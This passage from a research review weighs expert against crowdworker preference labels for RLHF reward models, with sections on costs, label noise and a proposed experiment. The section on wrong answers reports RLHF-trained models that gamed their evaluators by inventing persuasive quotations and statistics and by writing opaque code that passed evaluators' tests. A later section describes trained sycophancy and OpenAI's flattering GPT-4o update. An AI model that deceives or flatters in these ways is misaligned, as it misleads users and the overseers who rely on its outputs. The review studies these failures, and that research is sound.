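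| Model | Published authors or machine imitations | Short stories by people and models | Drafts and edited versions | Published authors or student imitations | Crowd votes from LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from writers' edits | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
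| Skywork-8B | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

Pangram did well without judging quality, because a model can choose correctly in the first set just by recognizing machine-written text. Excluding that set, the new reward model averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Skywork-8B 53.0%. In both sets with published authors, the researchers also assumed the published author's text was better without having anyone compare the two.

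The edited drafts provide better evidence, because three professional writers ranked each group of versions. The new reward model chose the version the writers preferred 72.6% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 37.8% of the time, so it tended to choose the version they liked less. But these paragraphs come from the same collection as the training pairs, so the new model has the usual advantage of being tested on labels from the pool it was trained on.

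The researchers then used the reward model to select text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts between them, and copies of the two models, fine-tuned to imitate LAMP's edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below its draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random surviving revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three writers ranking each set. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26.

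The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% when they were more than three points apart. The overall rate is not far below the 72.6% at which InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another, and taste in prose probably varies more than those contractors' judgments did.

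The random revision ranked only slightly above the draft, although it had passed the filter. Imitating expert edits therefore seems to have helped less than choosing among the resulting revisions with a reward model trained on those edits. It's unclear how much the experts' taste contributed to that choice, because nobody used Skywork-8B or a reward model trained on crowd labels to choose from the same revisions.

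In a further analysis, Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the reward model with 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students. They assigned every paragraph by an award-winning author a score of 10 and every student paragraph a 7.5. When writers and language models received detailed instructions, the retrained reward model gave the students' work a median score of 8.6 and the best language models' work about 7.0. The large gap between people and language models may partly reflect the assigned scores.

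### How general reward models judge creative writing

General reward models also did poorly on a second set of writing preferences. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, ranging from poems to cover letters. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

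Eleven annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. They came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing creative writing and received eight hours of training. The researchers did not require a degree or a publication record, so the annotators count as experts by skill. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

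Four standard reward models, which output a single score for each text, averaged 52.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Ying and colleagues conclude that such models mostly learn to detect errors and fail to capture creativity or style.

The models vary somewhat around that average. One got 62.6% of the English pairs right, which is well above chance with 1,200 pairs. Another was built for mathematics, so it should not be expected to do well on poetry. Its published English results are identical to a third model's in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out both models' English results raises the average to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds.

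The benchmark controls for length less well than its description suggests. The researchers rejected pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. A few very long texts account for much of that gap, since the medians were about 962 and 792. A reward model that favored longer texts would probably have done better than chance, so a bias toward length doesn't explain the poor scores.

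Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The best of the three got 81.8% of the English pairs right, though the paper's abstract gives that figure for the whole group. On average, the three got about 65% right across the two languages. A reward model's design may therefore matter as well as the source of its labels, but the benchmark can't separate their effects because the models also had different training data. To test whether the reward model trained on writers' edits learned a taste that other experts share, researchers could run it on these pairs.

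### Wrong answers that sound right

A writer can spot a cliché by reading the page, but a rater has to open the source to tell whether a quotation is invented. A rater who doesn't check may favor an answer because it sounds right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs. The researchers trained both models with PPO and had people judge their output before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program.

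Only this final evaluation had a time limit. The training rewards came from other sources. For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained to imitate earlier evaluators, whose instructions had set no time limit, and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they used no human labels and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

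| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. With the first reward used for the reading task, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They were not putting in less effort. They spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

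The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found persuasive, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The coding model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often.

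Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only the first few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Training could therefore teach the policy little except how to sound convincing, since the policy usually lacked the information it needed and the reward models couldn't check its answers against the passage.

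They reran the setting with Chatbot Arena votes using a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. They attribute the original model's exploitation of its reward entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up doesn't quite support that. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompting also mattered. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the prompts, which they think could explain some of the effect.

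*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. That makes the experiment a reasonable model of raters who can't check an answer, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary preference training misleads people.

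Expertise helps these raters only if it lets them check the answer. A physician may notice an impossible dose from memory, but she can't catch an invented quotation from a patient's chart she hasn't seen. The evaluators here had some relevant skills and still accepted many wrong answers. Wen and colleagues did not compare them with more capable people, so the study can't show how much further training would have helped. Giving raters the source document may help a developer more than hiring raters with better degrees.

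### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

People can also reward an answer for agreeing with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win in existing preference data. The paper also summarizes a mathematical account of how training amplifies this tendency, known as sycophancy. Write $a=1$ if an answer endorses the user's mistaken claim and $a=0$ if it doesn't. For the ideal policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$,

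$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[a]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(a, r).$$

Endorsement therefore becomes more common as the penalty $\beta$ falls, provided that endorsing answers score higher on average. If they all score $\delta$ higher than the rest, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the starting policy endorses the claim 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. If raters prefer the endorsing answer 52.5% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the ideal policy endorses the claim 54% of the time. If they prefer it 62% of the time, $\delta$ is about 0.5 and the ideal policy endorses the claim more than 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, but a mild preference among raters can clearly become a strong tendency in a model. The same arithmetic applies to any preference that experts bring to their labels.

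Raters don't always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three datasets and found that crowdworker labels in HH-RLHF and votes in Chatbot Arena often favor the more validating answer, while Community Alignment often penalizes it. The paper attributes these preferences to particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions. Users are also often right, so agreeing with them is often correct, but a model could learn from those cases that agreement is rewarded in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that when sycophancy grows during training, it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

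The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the user ratings may not have been the only cause.

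OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model, giving more weight to the users' favorable reaction than to the testers' vague doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

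This episode didn't test whether training on expert judgments works better than training on the crowd's. The testers were staff who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, and they judged a finished model rather than labeling pairs to train one. The users were reacting to answers about their own lives, whereas a crowdworker compares answers to a stranger's question. OpenAI also doesn't say whose judgments, if any, were behind its main reward signal. The episode shows that a model can please people in a short trial while behaving in ways the developer considers harmful, and that someone who knows what to look for may notice first.

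### When experts and users want different things

OpenAI's testers had good reason to overrule the users, because flattery can harm people who enjoy it. Preferences about prose style or the amount of detail usually carry no such risk. If a model learns these preferences from professional writers or physicians, ordinary users may like its answers less.

Some evidence for this risk comes from the reward model trained on writers' edits. On 1,959 crowd votes from LM Arena, it matched the voters only 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about two points, so its training had taught it nothing useful about these voters' choices. But if the writers' taste were the opposite of the voters', the score should have been well below 50%. The votes may also have depended on qualities other than prose, such as whether an answer followed the request, and some answers were much longer than the paragraphs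 in the training data. Even o3, the best model on these votes, matched only 59.6% of them.

The literary reader study is stronger evidence that trained writers and other readers want different things, but it also suggests that the conflict is avoidable, because fine-tuning on an author's books brought the two groups' verdicts closer together. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports majority verdicts from an experiment of the same design. In those verdicts, the groups differed on writing quality by 38.7 percentage points for prompted text and 6.7 points after fine-tuning, when both preferred the machine's writing. Prose that satisfies trained writers can evidently please other readers too. However, the fine-tuning used books, not expert preference labels, so it doesn't show what a model trained on those labels would write.

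Training on expert judgments may also lead models to give too much detail. Clinicians on MedArena cited depth more often than accuracy, and Nvidia's English-trained policy wrote answers more than three times as long as its starting model's. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that human annotators had a slight tendency to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but the shorter one when it was very large. A reward model that learns from moderate differences could still train a policy to write longer answers than people like. This could happen with any raters, and many of Nvidia's had no specialist qualifications, so these findings aren't good evidence against experts in particular.

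The evidence for the risk therefore comes from labels and from one reward model's scores, and none of it shows that ordinary users dislike a policy because it was trained on expert judgments. A good way to look for such evidence would be to have general readers rank Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's 100 sets of drafts and revisions, which nine writers have already ranked. General readers agree with one another so little, though, that each set would probably need about twenty of them instead of three.

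## How cost and quantity confound the comparison

Twenty general readers may cost less than three professional writers, so whether expert labels are better may depend on whether a developer compares equal numbers of labels or equal spending. Expert labels could easily produce a better model than the same number of crowd labels, but a worse one than the crowd labels the same money would buy.

### How many crowd labels equal one expert label

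Suppose experts pick the right answer 95% of the time and crowdworkers 80%, and their mistakes are random and independent. In the label-error formula used earlier, $e$ is 0.05 for experts and 0.20 for crowdworkers. If attentive raters would choose answer A with probability $p$, the observed rate $p'$ satisfies $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$.

One way to value a label is by how much it helps establish which side of one half $p'$ is on. The observed share from $n$ labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{p'(1-p')/n}$. Its expected distance from an even split, measured in standard errors and squared, is therefore about

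$$n \cdot \frac{(p'-\tfrac12)^2}{p'(1-p')},$$

and the fraction is what each label contributes.

When most pairs are near ties, $p'(1-p')$ is close to $\tfrac14$ for both groups, so only the factor $(1-2e)^2$ differs. One expert label is then worth $(0.9/0.6)^2$, or 2.25, crowd labels. When each pair has one clear right answer, $p$ is 1 and $p'$ is $1-e$. The fraction is $0.45^2/(0.05 \times 0.95)$, or 4.26, for an expert and $0.30^2/(0.20 \times 0.80)$, or 0.56, for a crowdworker, so an expert label is worth about 7.6 crowd labels. The experts' advantage is larger in clear cases because all disagreement comes from mistakes, whereas even perfect raters would disagree on near ties.

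Counting votes gives a similar ratio for the clear cases. A majority of five such crowdworkers is right 94% of the time and a majority of seven 97%, compared with 95% for one expert. But the ratio drops if the developer wants more certainty. A majority of three experts is right 99.3% of the time, and it takes thirteen crowdworkers to match that, or a little over four per expert. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) uses another measure, the information per label, to bound how few labels can distinguish two classifiers. For a labeler with error rate $e$, this equals $(1-2e)\ln((1-e)/e)$, which makes an expert label worth only 3.2 crowd labels. The ratio of 7.6 is therefore toward the high end of these estimates.

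If an expert label costs $10 and a crowd label $1, then $1,000 buys 100 expert labels or 1,000 crowd labels. The 1,000 crowd labels are worth about 444 expert labels in near ties and 132 in clear cases, so they are the better purchase in both, though only narrowly in clear cases. If experts are right 97% of the time, an expert label in clear cases is worth 13.5 crowd labels, which makes expert labels the better purchase there, at least by the first measure.

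The pairs also cost money. If every label goes to a new pair, and each pair costs $c$ dollars to produce, the tenfold price ratio shrinks to $(10+c)/(1+c)$. This is 7.6 when $c$ is about 0.37, and 2.25 when $c$ is 6.20. A developer who pays people to write difficult prompts could easily spend more than 37 cents per pair. Crowdworkers could relabel existing pairs to avoid this expense, but then the model would be trained on fewer distinct pairs.

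### When the crowd prefers the wrong answer

The calculation changes if the mistakes are systematic. Suppose 60% of crowdworkers prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because it is longer. As in the earlier example of a bonus for length, more labels then make the wrong verdict more certain, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The formula for a label's value doesn't reflect this, because it squares the distance from one half and so gives the same result whether 60% of workers are right or 60% are wrong.

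When an expert label costs ten times as much as a crowd label, a small share of such pairs is enough to reverse the result. Suppose crowdworkers are misled in this way on a tenth of the pairs and are right 80% of the time on the rest. Nine crowd labels cost slightly less than one expert label. Their majority vote is right on 98% of the ordinary pairs and 27% of the misleading ones, or 91% overall. A single expert is right on 95%, provided the misleading pairs don't fool experts too. By this calculation, the expert label is the better purchase once misleading pairs make up more than about 4% of the dataset.

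The size of the budget also matters, because buying more crowd labels eventually stops helping if the labels have systematic errors. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found that the best choice of labels changed with the budget, although their cheap labels came from a small language model instead of crowdworkers. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two-way classification tasks, with correct labels at a notional $1 each and cheap labels at $0.10. Cheap labels alone gave the best results with $64 or less, a mixture did best between $256 and $512, and correct labels alone did best from $1,024.

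Those thresholds probably don't carry over to preference data, because the tasks had known answers and the researchers wanted to bring out knowledge the model already had. Cheap labels were never worth buying for a general-knowledge test, since GPT-4o mini needed as few as 16 correctly labelled examples to do well on it, but 16 comparisons would not teach a model how much detail a patient wants.

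### What labels cost

Published crowd prices for preference labels are mostly below a dollar. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 for a comparison of two Reddit summaries, based on Google Cloud's list price of about 11 cents per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and any difference between expert and crowd prices. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 6.3 yuan for three labels on each pair, or about 30 US cents per label. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers paid $18 an hour on Mechanical Turk and spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single answers, an average of 17 cents per judgment.

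Cost estimates also depend on how the buyer calculates them. *CrowdAgent* (2025) lists several ways to price human labels for one classification dataset. One is a flat 1.5 cents per item. Another assumes five people spend ten seconds each at $15 an hour, which comes to about 21 cents per item, fourteen times as much.

Discarding bad labels raises the price of the usable ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether uses of "they" were singular or plural, at a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75. The paper also calculates a price per 100 correct labels, $59.82 for the crowd and $85.13 for the students, but the crowd figure appears to be based on the nominal price, which excludes the cost of the rejected work.

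Expert prices are harder to find. The MFA writers in the literary reader study earned $7.50 to $10 per comparison, which included written reasons. *Training large language models on my loved ones’ data*, an essay by circe, who trains language models, describes advertised rates on the platform Outlier of $50 an hour for mathematics work and $80 an hour for people with doctorates. A friend of circe's found that half the tasks were reviews at $25 an hour, and he earned nothing when the model solved his question too quickly. These hourly rates are mostly for correcting a model's reasoning, so they can only suggest a price for preference labels.

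At $80 an hour, a two-minute comparison costs $2.70 and a ten-minute one costs $13. That is 4 to nearly 80 times the crowd price of 17 to 67 cents, before adding the vendor's share. *Calpric* (2020) compared law students with Mechanical Turk workers on another task, answering questions about privacy policies. The two groups produced almost the same number of accepted labels per request, but each accepted label cost about nine times as much from the students. A tenfold difference is therefore a reasonable assumption for a worked example, but prices vary too much to rely on it in a contract.

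Vendors' figures need more caution. Claru's *Why Crowdsourced RLHF Fails for Code and Math Models* is a sales page from a company that supplies expert raters. It lists $0.02 to $0.09 for a crowd label and $50 to $120 for an expert one, with no source for either. It states that experts cost 50 to 100 times as much, but its own prices imply a ratio of at least 550. In the example above, an expert label was worth at most 7.6 crowd labels, so lower random error alone couldn't justify either premium.

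### The claim that experts need 6–7% as many labels

Claru defends the premium by saying that a reward model trained on experts' preferences needs only 6–7% as many preference pairs to match one trained on crowdworkers' preferences. It cites "Wang et al." on "Reinforcement Learning from Transformative Human Feedback". The actual paper is *RLTHF*, by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), and the "T" stands for "Targeted". *RLTHF* did not compare experts with crowdworkers.

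Researchers compared a dataset labelled entirely by people with one labelled mostly by GPT-4o. To build the second dataset, they had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. They automatically reversed the labels it disagreed with most and used human labels for the next most doubtful pairs. Then they trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

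On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These labels came from the crowdworkers and contractors who had annotated the two public datasets, not from recruited experts, and the fully human comparison used the same labels. The 6–7% is therefore the share of human labeling needed when GPT-4o labeled the rest.

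Even that saving is less certain than it looks, because the researchers altered the human labels first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed those it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries), and treated the result as correct in every experiment. The experiments therefore needed a fully labelled dataset to begin with, and the labels they counted as correct came partly from a reward model. Those labels are probably easier for another reward model to learn than people's actual choices.

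Some evidence supports the altered labels. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train policies on several versions of the data. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' answers with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF: win rate (%) | Reddit summaries: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
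| Targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human, altered | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| All human, original | 51.0 | 59.4 |

The choice of test prompts gives each figure a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and variation in training would add more. The targeted labels' lead over the altered human ones is therefore small, but their lead over random spot checks on HH-RLHF is probably real. Much of the gain came from repeating each human label four times in the training data and dropping many doubtful pairs. In a version that began with GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds with these two steps raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%, while the same amount of human labeling without them raised it only to 75.8%.

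Claru's own figures also contradict its claim. Buying 6–7% as many labels at 50 to 100 times the price costs three to seven times as much. Claru still calls experts "cost-competitive or cheaper" because it also counts the cost of repairing models trained on bad labels, which it puts at $50,000 to $200,000 each time.

Targeting could nonetheless make experts affordable. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, and labeling them all at $0.67 each would cost about $108,000. Expert labels for 6% of them at $10 each would cost $97,000, plus the cost of the machine labels. Xu and colleagues did not test whether experts would correct GPT-4o's mistakes better than crowdworkers.

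### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer who chooses crowdworkers must still decide whether to collect several labels per pair or spread the labels over more pairs. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that when a test set is used to find the more accurate of two classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels, spreading the labels is usually better. This applies to comparing two reward models, since each one classifies answers as better or worse.

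Suppose each rater is right with probability $q$, which must be above one half. A majority of three is right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. The better classifier's expected lead on the test is proportional to how far label accuracy exceeds chance, so three labels per item multiply that lead by

$$\frac{2(3q^2-2q^3)-1}{2q-1} = 1 + 2q(1-q).$$

For crowdworkers who are right 80% of the time, taking the majority vote of three labels per item makes the lead 1.32 times as large, and this factor can never exceed 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items makes the lead $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, times as large relative to its random variation. This comparison gives only the intuition, but the full proof covers large budgets, and a numerical search of nearly five billion smaller cases found no exception.

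The theorem requires, among other conditions, that errors in the test labels not favor the worse classifier. This condition matters a great deal for comparing rater groups because, if crowdworkers label the test pairs, their mistakes will tend to match those of the reward model trained on crowd labels. More test pairs would then make a developer more confident in the wrong winner. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for cases where new items are expensive or where the developer needs an exact accuracy instead of a ranking.

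For training, the evidence is mixed on whether it is better to recheck old examples or add new ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that rechecking old examples became more valuable than adding new ones as the error rate rose. Dorner and Hardt cite earlier work that found the opposite for language models fine-tuned on labels with realistic error rates.

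The kind of error may explain some of this. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, show that noisy labels can be as informative as true ones when raters err only because cases are difficult and split in proportion to the true odds. Several sets of such labels can even be more informative than one true set, because the splits show which cases are close. Similarly, a Bradley-Terry model should learn a split such as 55 to 45 when two responses are nearly tied. Crowdworkers who disagree with experts 20% of the time may therefore do less harm than the first calculation implies, if the disagreements fall on the close pairs.

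### Selective checking and labels from users

Other projects also reserve human effort for pairs a machine is likely to mislabel. CrowdAgent assigns most items to machines and sends the ambiguous ones to people. Liu and colleagues, who used human checks to guide machine labeling for their Skywork reward models, acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. Cheaper labeling can apply one group's standard to millions of pairs, which makes it more important to choose that group carefully.

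A developer could also avoid paying raters by asking the people who use the product. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. Their solution is to draw the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer a share $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

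$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12).$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who clicks at random. After 50 comparisons, the random clicker's share has a standard error of about 7 points, so the two can usually be told apart. An algorithm estimates $\eta$ for each user, and the developer drops the least attentive users.

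Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who, when attentive, chose according to a reward model. Keeping the top 80% of users raised the DPO-trained policy's win rate over its starting model by 1 to 6 points in all four main tests. The filter made no difference when both answers came from the same model, as the formula predicts.

Real users would be harder to judge. As Cai and Li point out, a fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same record as a user who would always prefer it but pays attention only a fifth of the time. Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that $\mu$ is known and equal for everyone. Without that assumption, the filter could discard careful people whose tastes differ from the majority's. It also can't detect a user who reads closely and chooses the more flattering answer, which was the danger when OpenAI used thumbs-up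 ratings.

### What the main comparisons held fixed

The table lists the comparisons that come closest to testing the effect of better raters or better data. "Yes" means the item was the same on both sides, a question mark means the available accounts don't show whether it was, and a dash means the item doesn't apply. "Vendor" includes any recruitment source.

| Comparison | Prompts | Answers | Instructions | Label count | Filtering | Vendor | Base model | Budget |
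|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: experts and crowdworkers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | – | ? |
| Wu and Aji: experts and crowdworkers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | ? | – | No |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: MFA and general readers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | – | No |
| Kohlenberg and colleagues: researchers and vendors | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | ? | No | Yes | ? |
| HelpSteer3-Preference: STEM and General | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
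| InstructGPT and HH-RLHF | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | ? |
| Llama 2: different vendors | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | No | ? | ? |
| LIMA: filtered and unfiltered answers | No | No | – | Yes | No | – | Yes | – |
| Skywork: raters with and without tools | No | No | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Xu and colleagues: targeted and full human labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The studies with the best-matched sets of expert and crowdworker labels did not train models on them. The studies that did train models on human labels changed the prompts, the instructions or the number of labels along with the raters, except for Xu and colleagues, who used the same raters throughout. Kohlenberg and colleagues came closest to a full test, but their experts had also written the guidelines and labelled the test set.

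### An experiment that would isolate expertise

The comparison of MultiPref's expert and crowd labels proposed earlier would be a cheap pilot, using the 9,846 pairs that remain after applying the length limit from *ResponseRank*. But it couldn't show whether any advantage came from the experts' knowledge or from the care they took.

A new study could separate the two by having experts work both inside and outside their fields. Suppose researchers prepare 4,000 training pairs, half on medicines and half on income tax, and recruit pharmacists, tax accountants and graduates with neither background. All three groups get the same hourly pay, training, instructions and reference tools. Two people from each group label each pair, and the researchers keep all the labels, even when people disagree.

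The researchers then assemble two expert datasets. One combines the pharmacists' labels on medicines with the accountants' labels on tax, and the other swaps the two groups. Both datasets cover the same pairs, with equal numbers of labels from the same people, so a difference between the resulting models can't come from higher pay or stricter recruitment. It should come from knowledge of the subject, though raters might also try harder in their own field. Recording the time they spend on each pair would help check whether they do.

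The graduates' labels would show whether experts working outside their fields have any advantage over other well-paid raters. The comparison at equal cost also requires ordinary crowdworkers paid the market rate. If a label takes three minutes at $80 an hour, it costs $4, and each group's 8,000 labels cost $32,000. The same sum buys about 48,000 crowd labels at $0.67 each, or twelve per pair. Labels for the whole study would cost about $128,000, before vendors' fees and the cost of writing the questions. This is about a quarter of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as typical for a smaller data contract.

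The test should use another 2,000 pairs whose correct answers come from drug references and tax rules, so that no rater group sets the standard. That many pairs would be enough to detect a difference of about two percentage points if the reward models disagree on a fifth of them. Each set of labels would need around 30 training runs from the same base model, given the variation that *ResponseRank* found. The researchers could then use the reward models to train policies, with the same prompts and number of steps, and check the correctness and length of the policies' answers.

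Repeating the reward-model training on a quarter of the labels and then on half would show whether the crowd's results are still improving as labels are added or have levelled off below the experts'. If the researchers plot the scores once against the number of labels and once against their cost, the developer can answer both questions from the same training runs.
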